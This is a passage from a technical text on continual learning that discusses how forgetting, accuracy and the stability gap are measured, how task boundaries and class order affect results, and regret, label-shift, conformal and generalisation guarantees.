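Average accuracy is 70% after the final task and 79.2% when averaged over the ends of all three tasks. The common formula gives forgetting of (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points. De Lange and colleagues' version gives 27.5 because it measures the drop on task 1 from its initial accuracy of 80% rather than its later peak of 85%.

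These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In class-incremental Split MNIST, a model that guesses at random among the digits seen so far scores 50% after task 1 and 10% after task 5. Its scores after the five tasks average 22.8%, and its average forgetting is 16 points, even though it learned nothing. For CIFAR-100, *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* reports a floor of 3.7% for training without replay and a ceiling of 49.7% for training on all the data together. Plain replay with 10,000 stored items reached 21.8%, about 44% of the ceiling.

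### A balanced test is a choice of target mix

If a model's accuracy on class k is aₖ, its score on a test with class frequencies πₖ is Σₖ πₖaₖ. Suppose one model has 90% accuracy on the two most recent classes and 40% on eight older ones, while another has 60% on all ten.

| Share of the test from the two recent classes | Model with 90% and 40% | Model with 60% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5% | 60% |
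| 20% (all classes equal) | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% |

The first model scores higher when the recent classes make up more than 40% of the test. On a balanced test, it scores ten points lower, and that is the right comparison for someone who will encounter all ten classes equally often or cares equally about each. The last row is a better guide for a shop whose customers mostly photograph new products.

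*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) always tests on the union of all the tasks' distributions. *Time-Varying Propensity Score to Bridge the Gap between the Past and Present* (2022) instead tests with the class frequencies of the next time step, which suits a system that will be used on data from the near future.

Weighting tasks equally also weights classes unequally when tasks have different numbers of classes. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, built some streams with between two and ten classes per task and tested on equal amounts of data from each task. A class from a two-class task then counts five times as much as one from a ten-class task.

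If a paper gives the accuracy for every class, readers can compute the overall accuracy for any class mix, as long as the inputs within each class stay the same. They can't compute how well the model would do after a prior correction for that mix, because that depends on the model's class scores for individual items.

### The same stream with different boundaries

When the labels don't mark task boundaries, the evaluator has to choose them, and the measured forgetting depends on that choice even if the model stays the same.

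Suppose a model trains on four stretches of a stream in turn. Its accuracy on a stretch is 90% immediately after training on it, 70% after one further stretch, 60% after two and 55% after three. If each stretch is a task, average forgetting is (35 + 30 + 20)/3, or 28.3 points. If the first two stretches form one task and the last two form another, accuracy on the first task falls from 80% to 57.5%, so forgetting is 22.5 points. Final average accuracy is 68.75% in both cases.

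Korte and colleagues argue that if the learner never uses the task boundaries, only measures defined by tasks should change in this way. But many learners do use them. EWC estimates the importance of its parameters at the end of each task, and if a learner makes several passes over each task, the task length determines which data it repeats before moving on. Korte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network whose weights moved along a fixed path. They divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, always with 10,000 training items in total. With more tasks, the learner was better at retaining the parts of the path that were similar to the end of the path and worse at retaining the dissimilar parts.

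Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested the effect of task length on 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider. A small transformer used two days of data about one network address to predict the average duration of the address's connections in the next ten minutes. They kept the stream, model and training budget fixed and varied only the task length, using 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so the weekdays shift by the same amount from one task to the next in all three cases.

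They compared plain fine-tuning, replay, EWC and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the model's outputs on the new data. The table gives the results for 9, 30 and 44 days, in that order. Error is the mean squared error times 1,000. Forgetting is how far a task's error has risen from its earlier minimum, and positive backward transfer means the error on a task fell after the model had learned it.

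| Method | Error | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 | 0.36 / 0.10 / −5.65 |
| Replay | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 | 1.67 / 0.45 / −1.95 |
| EWC | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 | 0.60 / 0.11 / 0.75 |
| LwF | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 | 0.89 / 0.21 / 0.62 |

EWC has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. A researcher who happened to choose 30-day tasks would conclude that this stream causes almost no forgetting and needs no special method, but fine-tuning leads to severe forgetting with 44-day tasks.

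The errors are not fully comparable across the columns, because Filat and colleagues divided the target by its largest training value within each task, so moving a boundary also changes the scale of the errors. Longer tasks tend to have larger maximums, which would shrink the errors, so the scaling doesn't obviously explain the jump at 44 days. Training also stopped early when the validation loss stopped improving, so the number of updates may have differed despite the common budget. Differences as small as 12.57 versus 12.58 are not meaningful here.

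### Checking the boundaries before training

Filat and colleagues also propose a measure of how fragile a set of boundaries is, called boundary-profile sensitivity, which requires no trained model. It starts from the Wasserstein distance between the data of two tasks, the least average amount by which the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distances between neighbouring tasks form one profile, and those between tasks further apart form another. Filat and colleagues then shift every boundary at random by up to one day and recompute both profiles. If D₁ and D₂ are the distances between the old and new versions of the two profiles, the total change is

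√(½D₁² + ½D₂²),

and the sensitivity is its average over the random shifts. If a one-day burst of traffic falls on the last day of a task, for instance, moving the boundary back by a day puts the burst into the next task and changes how much both tasks differ from their neighbours.

The sensitivity averaged 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. Filat and colleagues conclude that short tasks are more fragile. Some of the difference comes from the design of the measure, since one day is 11% of a 9-day task but only 2% of a 44-day one.

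Low sensitivity also doesn't identify a good choice of boundaries, because sensitivity was lowest at 44 days, where all four methods had their highest errors. Similar profiles didn't mean similar errors either. The 30- and 44-day profiles were the most alike, at a distance of 0.75 compared with 0.85 between the 9- and 30-day profiles, but the errors at 30 days were far closer to those at 9 days. The measure can show whether a small shift in the boundaries would change the structure of the tasks, but not whether it would change the ranking of methods.

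### The order of the classes

Even with a fixed number of classes per task, a benchmark can group and order the classes in many ways. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split six classes into three tasks of two, which allows 6!/(2!)³ = 90 different streams, and ran all of them. For one method that adapts a pretrained network to CIFAR-100, final accuracy differed by up to 20% between the easiest and hardest streams.

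Papers usually average over three to five random orders. Three random draws from the 90 streams would include the easiest or the hardest stream only about 7% of the time. Lai and colleagues find that the usual procedure also badly underestimates the variance. Part of the underestimate comes from the formula they give for current practice, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two and so yields, on average, two thirds of the true variance. The mean over random orders is unbiased, so their claim that random orders tend to overestimate the mean can only be true of particular draws.

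To address this, they test one easy, one hard and one random order, using a language model to measure how similar the class names are and so find the easy and hard orders. For most methods, streams were harder when similar classes arrived in the same task. The car-and-truck example suggests the opposite, because the difficulty there came from similar classes in different tasks. Pretrained features that already separate such classes may explain the difference.

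### What tests at task ends miss

De Lange and colleagues tested models after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on earlier tasks often collapsed as soon as a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap. To measure it, they take the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any step since the model learned it, and average these minima:

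(1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ minₛ aₛ(j).

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet in 20 tasks, plain replay had a final average accuracy of 32.9%. Their figures imply about 72% on the newest task and 31% on the 19 earlier ones. The average minimum on the earlier tasks was 0.5%. Testing only once every 1,000 steps gave 3.6%, so even fairly frequent tests missed the deepest drops. (The minima can fall at different steps, so the model was not necessarily this bad at every earlier task at once.)

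The drop is larger when the tasks differ more. On three tasks of rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points and the average minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

The gradient rule for softmax scores explains why replay takes effect too late. If the model gives the class of a replayed old item a probability of 0.99, the item raises that class's score by only 0.01 times the learning rate. A new item whose class has a probability near zero raises its class's score by almost a hundred times as much. New items therefore dominate the first updates, and replay counteracts them only once the probabilities of the old classes have fallen. De Lange and colleagues measured such near-zero replay gradients at the task changes in Split MNIST. They point out that EWC has the same weakness, because its penalty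 is zero until the parameters have moved.

A larger buffer can't remove the gap completely. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found a severe drop in performance even when the learner replayed all past data. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in agents that learn by trial and error. Their agents learned three pole-balancing tasks that differed only in how the observations were encoded, and kept practising all the tasks so far in equal shares. With each of the four learning algorithms, performance on an earlier task fell sharply after at least one task change, then recovered partly or fully.

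Pusch and colleagues also tested points on the straight line between the model's parameters at the end of one task and its parameters at the end of the next. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high all along this line, so a path without the drop existed, but training didn't follow it.

More gradual changes help. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually raises the weight of the new task's items from zero, which made the drop much smaller. In the paper that defines average anytime accuracy, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues test a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights. This raised the accuracy of plain replay from 26.2% to 36.3% on the same 100-class subset of ImageNet and greatly improved the worst-case measures.

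How much the gap matters depends on how people use the model. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports a similar dip in a language model's common-sense performance during training on medical text. Users never see the dip if the developer trains a copy of the model and releases it after performance recovers. But a robot that acts with the same network it is updating would perform worse during the dip.

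### Training on the same data shuffled

A low score on a stream can have causes other than the changing distribution. To check, researchers can train the same network on the same data in random order, which removes the change in distribution and keeps everything else the same.

Wang and colleagues did this for a single pass over CIFAR-100. A network trained from scratch stayed below 10% accuracy even on the shuffled stream, where no class was absent for long. Adding replay and other techniques gradually raised accuracy towards 20%. On CIFAR-10, taking more gradient steps on each batch worked about as well as those techniques for the same computing time. This suggests that much of the failure came from too little training rather than from forgetting.

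A single pass can score above 10%. With plain replay, Huang and colleagues reached a final accuracy of 19.8% on CIFAR-100, although the classes arrived in ten tasks. Because results differ this much between setups, a shuffled control has to use the same network, batch size, number of updates and measure as the run it is meant to explain.

In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) used a control for learners that can make many passes over each task. They split the data into ten equal chunks, each containing every class in the same proportions, and trained on one chunk at a time. The table shows the final accuracy of DER++ in percent.

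| Dataset | All data together | Ten balanced chunks | Ten tasks with different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 63.4 | 53.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 60.6 | 50.5 | 39.0 |

About half of the total loss occurred without any change in the distribution. With 50 chunks, plain training reached 100% accuracy on each chunk, but after the next few chunks, accuracy on that data fell to about the same level as on unseen test images. This is forgetting in the ordinary sense, and the stability gap also appeared in these streams.

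Lee and Storkey also found that continual-learning methods did no better than plain training on balanced chunks, except that stored items helped when chunks were very small. The methods evidently help only with changes in the classes. Without the middle column, a reader would attribute all 20.7 points lost on CIFAR-100 to the class order, when only 10.4 of them depend on it.

### Tuning on the whole stream

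Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the designer chooses before training. In continual learning, designers usually choose them by training on the entire stream with many different settings and keeping whichever gives the best final accuracy. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) warned that this breaks the rule that the learner may visit each task only once. The learner in the final run makes a single pass, but its settings already contain information about every later task.

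*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a remedy that uses two separate streams. The designer may go through one as often as necessary to choose the settings, and the learner then goes through the other only once.

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, applied this idea in more than 8,000 experiments. They tried 30 random combinations of settings on one dataset, each with five class orders, then evaluated the chosen settings on another dataset with the same number of tasks and classes. In one test, the datasets were two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes. On the classes used for tuning, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their papers had reported. On the other classes, the recent methods FOSTER and MEMO did much worse than three older ones. A method called DER, which adds a new network for each task and is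 unrelated to the DER that stores old scores, did well on both sets.

Pretrained networks gave similar results. RanPAC was usually the best method, but it did badly in several tests where the two datasets had little in common. Cha and Cho conclude that the usual procedure greatly overestimates recent methods.

Lee and colleagues reached a milder conclusion, that knowing the stream in advance gave no reliable advantage. They compared tuning on the whole stream with four realistic alternatives, including tuning on the first task only and keeping those settings for the rest. They tested five replay methods, among them ER-ACE and DER++, on four image datasets, and no tuning procedure was consistently better than the others. Tuning on the first task also takes much less computation. With ten tasks and 30 combinations of settings, it requires about 40 rounds of training on a task, compared with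 about 300 for the whole stream.

The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Lee and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the strength of penalties, always on data from the stream that the learner would face. Cha and Cho tested methods with more settings, then applied those settings to other data. The drops in score they found therefore reflect both leakage and the difficulty of transferring settings between datasets, and their experiments don't separate the two. Leakage seems to matter little for simple replay methods on the standard benchmarks, but a newer method with many settings needs a test on a stream that its designer has not used.

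### What a report should state

Benchmark names leave much of this open. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks and found that papers have run Split CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task, often with a new random grouping in each run. Two papers can therefore report results under the same name for quite different streams. To make a score interpretable, a paper should state:

- the class frequencies of the test, and the accuracy for each class, so that readers can apply their own mix;
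- how it grouped and ordered the classes, how many orders it tried, and the lowest result as well as the mean;
- where the task boundaries fall, whether the learner uses them, and, for a stream without natural boundaries, the result for at least one other choice;
- how often it tested the model, and the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks between the task ends;
- the score of the same network on shuffled data, with the same memory and number of updates;
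- which data the designer used to choose the settings;
- what the network had learned before the stream began, including any overlap between its pretraining data and the test classes.

For many released language models, only the developer can supply the last item, because the training data are unpublished. Outside evaluators of such a model therefore measure forgetting from a starting point they can't fully describe.

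## Guarantees on average performance along the stream

Benchmark scores describe only the tested streams. Online learning theory provides bounds that hold for every stream, even one designed to make the learner fail. These bounds can limit the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus that of a chosen comparator on the same stream. A hard stream tends to raise both losses. The bounds can't guarantee few mistakes, because any learner gets about half the labels wrong if they are coin flips.

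### Static regret and online gradient descent

In each round t, the learner chooses parameters wₜ, receives the next item, incurs the loss ℓₜ(wₜ) and updates. Static regret compares its total loss with that of the best fixed parameters:

Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ) − min_w Σₜ ℓₜ(w)

The comparator has the benefit of hindsight, since the minimum takes the whole stream into account, but it can't change along the way.

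The standard algorithm, online gradient descent, takes a step against the gradient gₜ of the latest loss,

wₜ₊₁ = Π[wₜ − ηgₜ],

where Π returns the nearest allowed parameters if the step leads outside the allowed set. If the losses are convex, a short argument limits its regret. Suppose that the allowed set is convex, that no two allowed parameter vectors are further than D apart and that no gradient is longer than G. For any fixed comparator u, expanding the square gives

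‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − u) + η²G².

A convex loss lies above its tangents, so ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ gₜ·(wₜ − u). Each round in which the learner does much worse than u therefore also moves it closer to u, and the squared distance between them is at most D² to begin with. Adding up all T rounds gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

which equals DG√T if η = D/(G√T). The regret per round is then at most DG/√T, which shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer. No step of the argument involves a probability distribution, so the items can be dependent or sorted by class. It does need convex losses, which excludes deep networks but not a softmax layer on frozen features.

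For example, suppose a learner tracks the share of one class with a number w between 0 and 1. Its loss is (w − B)², where B is 1 if the item belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. Here D = 1 and G = 2. For 10,000 items, η is 0.005, each update moves w 1% of the way towards B, and the regret is at most 200.

Now suppose the first 5,000 items belong to the class and the other 5,000 don't. The best fixed value is 1/2, with a total loss of 2,500. The learner, starting from 1/2, has a total loss of about 63, so its regret is about −2,440. But it finishes with w almost at 0, as if the class had never appeared.

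### Negative regret without memory

The copying rule from the discussion of online accuracy is an even simpler case. Suppose a stream has ten tasks of 100 items, and each task has a single label that no other task shares. Copying the last label is wrong only on the first item of each task, or 10 times. Always predicting the best fixed label is wrong on nine of the tasks, so it makes 900 mistakes. The regret of copying is 10 − 900 = −890. Yet at the end the rule has stored only one label, and it would score 10% on a balanced test of the ten classes.

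A stronger comparator barely changes the result. Against a fixed image classifier that recognises all ten classes perfectly, copying has a regret of 10, or one mistake per hundred items. An image classifier with 75% accuracy in every class would make about 250 mistakes, so it would have much higher regret than copying, although it would score 75% on the final test. Each item contributes to regret only once, when it arrives, so forgetting an old class doesn't increase regret unless the class returns.

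A regret bound that holds for every stream is a stronger guarantee than low regret on one stream. Copying the previous label is always wrong when two labels alternate, so no good bound of this kind can hold for that strategy. A bound can also limit forgetting when old tasks return. If some fixed classifier is perfect on the whole stream and a learner's regret never exceeds 200 mistakes, the learner makes at most 200 mistakes in total, so it can make 20 mistakes on a returning task at most ten times. The bound doesn't limit forgetting of tasks that never return.

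### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

A fixed comparator is often too weak when the data change. Let Rₜ(w) be the expected loss under the distribution at time t. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best parameters for each round separately:

Σₜ Rₜ(wₜ) − Σₜ min_w Rₜ(w)

This comparator is much stronger, but it doesn't have to classify data from earlier tasks correctly either. In task 2 of Split MNIST, the minimum depends only on 2s and 3s, so parameters that misclassify every 0 can attain it.

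If the distribution may change completely in every round, no learner can keep dynamic regret low. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, therefore limit the total change with a variation budget V_T. They measure the change between two rounds as the largest difference between Rₜ(w) and Rₜ₋₁(w) over all w. When only class frequencies change, researchers usually add up the absolute changes in the class shares instead. At each task boundary in Split MNIST, the shares of two digits drop from 1/2 to 0 and those of two others rise from 0 to 1/2, a total change of 2, so the four boundaries give V_T = 8.

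The best possible worst-case rate, up to constants and logarithms, is

V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T.

The first term comes from the same trade-off that determines the best window for estimating drifting class shares. Suppose the learner restarts online gradient descent every r rounds. Each block adds static regret of order √r, so the T/r blocks add order T/√r in total. Within a block, the best fixed parameters also do worse than the changing comparator, which adds at most about r·V_T over the whole stream. The two contributions balance at r = (T/V_T)^(2/3), where each is V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3).

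With a million rounds and V_T = 1, the rate is about 11,000, or 0.011 per round if the unknown constants are 1. With V_T = 1,000, it is about 0.1 per round. Once the first term dominates, V_T must fall to an eighth of its value to halve the regret per round. If V_T grows in proportion to T, the regret per round doesn't shrink as the stream gets longer.

A learner that periodically discards everything can thus achieve the best rate, but choosing the right restart interval requires knowing V_T. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) removes this requirement, even for a learner that observes only noisy loss values at the points it tries, not gradients.

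### When only the class frequencies change

The theory is most useful for continual learning in online label shift, where the class shares change but p(x|y) stays fixed. A learner first trains a classifier on labelled data and then receives a stream of unlabelled inputs. If it knew the class shares qₜ(k) at time t, it could compute the expected loss from the old data alone,

Rₜ(w) = Σₖ qₜ(k) R₀ᵏ(w),

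where R₀ᵏ(w) is the average loss on the labelled items of class k. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* replaces the unknown shares with estimates from the inverted confusion matrix and takes a gradient step on the result. Some estimated shares can be negative, which can make the estimated loss non-convex. But the estimate is right on average and the true expected loss is convex, so the regret bound still holds in expectation.

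The best step size is proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3), but V_T is unknown. The paper's algorithm, ATLAS, therefore runs several copies of the learner, each with twice the step size of the one before (nine copies for 10,000 rounds). It averages their parameters, giving less weight to copies with higher estimated losses so far. This achieves the V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate without requiring V_T.

In simulations with 100 unlabelled items per round, the unadapted classifier had an error of 7.8% on a stream whose class shares switched abruptly at random times. A single copy, with a step size suited to static regret, reduced this to 5.5%, and ATLAS reduced it to 4.0%. When the shares drifted slowly, ATLAS and the single copy both had an error of 5.4%, while a simpler method that averages all past share estimates had an error of 4.7%. A variant that also predicts the next class shares from past patterns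 had an error of 3.2% on the abrupt stream with its best prediction rule.

Baby and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and only reweight its probabilities, using the prior correction described earlier with an estimate of the current mix as the target. An estimate of the current mix from a single input is right on average but very noisy. Their algorithm, FLH-FTL, therefore averages the estimates over stretches in which the mix changes little. Its total squared error in the class shares is of order T^(1/3) V_T^(2/3), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total absolute error is at most of order

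√(T · T^(1/3) V_T^(2/3)) = V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3).

If the loss changes at most in proportion to the error in the estimated class shares, the same rate holds for dynamic regret. Baby and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Their proof doesn't assume convexity, so the classifier can be a deep network or a random forest. Regret is measured against the same classifier reweighted with the true shares, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier performs well.

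The table shows their error rates in percent over 1,000 rounds of ten unlabelled items each. The class shares switched at random times. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. The last column corresponds to the comparator in the theorem.

| Dataset | No adaptation | ATLAS | Average of all past estimates | FLH-FTL | True shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
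| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 5.4 |
| EuroSAT | 13 | 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 12 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 3.7 |

FLH-FTL has the lowest error of the practical methods, but it is only slightly ahead of the plain average, and knowing the true shares would still cut the error by about half. ATLAS does worse than the plain average on three of the four datasets. In its own paper, ATLAS did better than the plain average on CIFAR-10, with an error of 15.0% against 17.1%. Baby and colleagues deliberately set aside less labelled data for adaptation and found that the competing methods improved with more, which probably explains much of the reversal.

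These guarantees exclude new classes, because every class must appear in the initial labelled data. Baby and colleagues also consider streams that reveal each label after the prediction. Their learner retrains on all past items and weights each one by its class's current share divided by that class's share when the item arrived. The bound requires every class share to stay above a fixed positive minimum in every round, so it does not cover Split MNIST. The learner must also store the whole stream. Another version trains continually on class-balanced batches from the stored data and then reweights the predictions. It achieved competitive accuracy with 5 to 15 times less computation, but has no proven guarantee.

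Later methods still assume fixed class-conditional distributions, at least in their basic form. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) also improves the features by training on the unlabelled inputs, with a similar regret bound. In *Efficient Non-stationary Online Learning by Wavelets*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues describe universal dynamic regret, which allows any sequence of comparators. A constant sequence gives static regret, and the best parameters for each round give the dynamic regret defined above. *Label Shift Meets Online Learning* (2025) proves a bound of this kind using a loss estimate that is always convex. The experiments in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* extend to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have far more classes than the datasets in the table.

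### How long a failure can last

Low dynamic regret limits only the average excess error. A learner with an average excess error of 5% over a million items could make all its excess errors on 50,000 consecutive items and match the comparator on the rest. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore study recovery time in models that adapt to unlabelled inputs during use. They define it as the number of steps after a change until the probability of an excess loss above ε stays at or below δ.

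For gradual changes, they approximate the stream by stretches with a fixed distribution. If there are S changes between stretches and recovery takes τ steps, the expected fraction of steps with too high a loss is at most

δ + (S + 1)τ/T.

With 100,000 steps, nine changes, a recovery time of 500 and δ = 5%, this is 10%. If the excess loss always lies between 0 and M, a bound of ρ on this fraction also limits the expected dynamic regret to T(ε + Mρ).

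Recovery takes longer when neighbouring items are alike, because each batch then contains less information. Zhou and colleagues account for this by dividing the batch size by 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ), where the dependence between items h steps apart is at most ϱʰ. In a sticky stream with p = 0.1, ϱ is 0.9 and the divisor is about 75. The exact calculation for class shares gave a divisor of only 19, so their bound is cautious here. Their model learns from a substitute loss that needs no labels. Strong dependence also made this loss point in the wrong direction, which caused Tent, a common adaptation method, to collapse.

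### A limited number of data sources

The variation budget is a poor measure of difficulty when a stream keeps switching between the same few sources. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments*, instead use K, an upper limit on how many different distributions occur in any one run of the stream. The distributions counted are those of the next input at each step, given all the earlier inputs. Switching back to an earlier distribution doesn't add to the count. The learner knows neither the distributions nor when they change.

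| Stream | K | V_T for the class shares |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, each task i.i.d. | 5 | 8 |
| Two tasks with different classes, alternating at every item | 2 | 2(T − 1) |
| Smooth drift with a new mix at every step | T | can be small |

In a sticky stream of ten classes, K is at most 11 if every image reveals its class, because the first image is drawn from the long-run mix and each later image has one of ten distributions, depending on the previous class. If the images are ambiguous, the next image's distribution depends on how probable each class was given all the past images, so K can grow as the stream gets longer.

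For two possible labels and a family of classifiers with VC dimension d, Wu and colleagues prove that some learner's expected static regret is at most of order

√(K·d·T·log T).

This holds even if an opponent chooses the labels, as long as K³d is sufficiently small compared with T. For some families, no learner can do better than order √(KdT). With K = 5, d = 10 and a million items, the upper bound is about 26,000 mistakes, or 2.6%, if the unknown constant is 1. Four times as many distributions would double the bound. With a new distribution at every step, the formula exceeds T, so it gives no useful limit on mistakes.

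Wu and colleagues also show why an older algorithm fails on such streams. It divides the stream into periods, each twice as long as the one before, and at the start of each period keeps only one classifier from every group that has agreed on all inputs so far. Suppose only input A appears before the last period, which covers about half of the stream, and only input B appears during it. If two classifiers agree on A but not on B, the algorithm keeps just one of them. It is then wrong on every B if the labels match the other classifier. The features u and v posed the same problem. Wu and colleagues' own algorithm starts a new period once a discarded classifier has disagreed too often with the one kept in its place. It must compare classifiers on all past inputs to do this, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a learner with a small buffer.

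### Adaptive conformal inference

Another kind of guarantee concerns prediction sets, which list several possible labels instead of one. A set covers an item if it contains the true label. Each label gets a score for how badly it fits the input, such as one minus the model's probability for it, and the set contains every label that scores below a threshold. With i.i.d. data, a threshold based on past scores gives the desired coverage, but it can become too strict when the stream changes.

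Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the threshold after every item. The set at time t contains the labels whose scores are within the lowest 1 − αₜ of recent scores, and αₜ changes by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the desired error rate and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and enlarges later sets, while a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss for every nine hits leaves αₜ unchanged. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents the method as online gradient descent on the pinball loss, which penalises a threshold more heavily for being too low than for being too high.

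The coverage bound needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every label, so the next item can't be a miss and αₜ rises. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next item is a miss and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ Σₜ(α − errₜ),

and since the left side is bounded, the average error must approach α:

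|(1/T) Σₜ errₜ − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 items and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up adaptation but makes set sizes less stable.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. A fixed α clearly failed in some periods for four of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version kept coverage over 500-day windows within the range expected if errors occurred independently at a 10% rate.

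*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) points out that a set listing every label always achieves coverage, so useful sets must also be small. The paper also drops the requirement that the learner receives every label. Its learner either requests the label or outputs a set without finding out whether it contained the label. The method controls both the expected coverage and the expected share of labels requested on any stream.

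### Coverage for each class

Average coverage can be 90% even when coverage for one class is 0%. If ten classes are equally frequent and the prediction sets always contain the true label for nine of them but never for the tenth, the average is exactly 90%. When the classes are well mixed, one item in ten is a miss, so the updates cancel on average and αₜ shows no trend.

The failure is clear when the stream is sorted by class. Suppose 1,000 items of the tenth class arrive in a row, with scores so high that only a set of all ten labels includes the true one. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, 23 misses in a row bring αₜ below zero. From then on, about nine in ten sets contain the true label, but only because those sets list every class. Coverage over the whole block is about 88%.

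With exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, the remedy is to give each class its own threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this by comparing a label's score only with the scores of past items from the same class. A learner with fewer than nine held-out items of a class can guarantee 90% coverage for that class only by including its label in every prediction set. With a buffer of five images per class, every set would therefore contain all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The survey *Conformal Prediction* (2024) also notes that having many classes may leave too few samples per class, and cites a method designed for this case.

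The learner can split the adaptive update by class in the same way, keeping a separate αₜ for each class and changing it only when an item of that class arrives. The proof above then works for each class, with T replaced by the number of items of that class. With a 90% target, a class with 500 items is guaranteed only about 54% coverage, while a class with 10,000 items is guaranteed coverage within 1.8 points of the target.

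Most later work has aimed at coverage over short periods or for groups of inputs. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds the error over shorter intervals even when the size of the shift is unknown. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a 2023 method whose guarantee covers all intervals of any length at once, and a 2022 method with guarantees for many overlapping groups of inputs, such as X-rays from one hospital. The true class can't define such a group, because it isn't available to the learner at prediction time.

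Even separate guarantees for each class cover only the items that appear in the stream. In Split MNIST, every 0 arrives in task 1, while the network is still learning to recognise 0s. By the end of task 5, recency bias may have pushed the probability of "0" close to zero on all images. No 0 has arrived since task 1 to change the threshold for that class, so the prediction sets could miss every 0 in a final test without violating the bound.

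## Guarantees about data not yet seen

A generalisation bound limits a model's error on items it has not received, which regret and coverage bounds do not. Such bounds are routine for i.i.d. data. For other streams, they need another assumption in place of i.i.d., and that assumption also determines which new items the bound covers.

### Where the usual argument uses i.i.d. data

For a fixed classifier f, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If all n items come from the same distribution P, the expected average loss is R(f), the error rate of f under P. This step uses the "identically distributed" half of i.i.d. If the items are also independent, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the average loss differs from R(f) by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

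Training picks the classifier after seeing the data, so the averages have to be accurate for all candidates at once. With N candidates, the probability that any average is off by more than ε is at most 2N·exp(−2nε²). For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 items and ε = 0.03, this is about 0.003%. Let R̂ be the error rate on the training items and f̂ the candidate for which it is lowest. If no average is off by more than ε, then for every candidate f,

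R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f) + ε ≤ R(f) + 2ε.

On new data from P, f̂ is therefore at most six percentage points worse than the best candidate. The argument extends to infinitely many candidates if their VC dimension (the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way) is finite.

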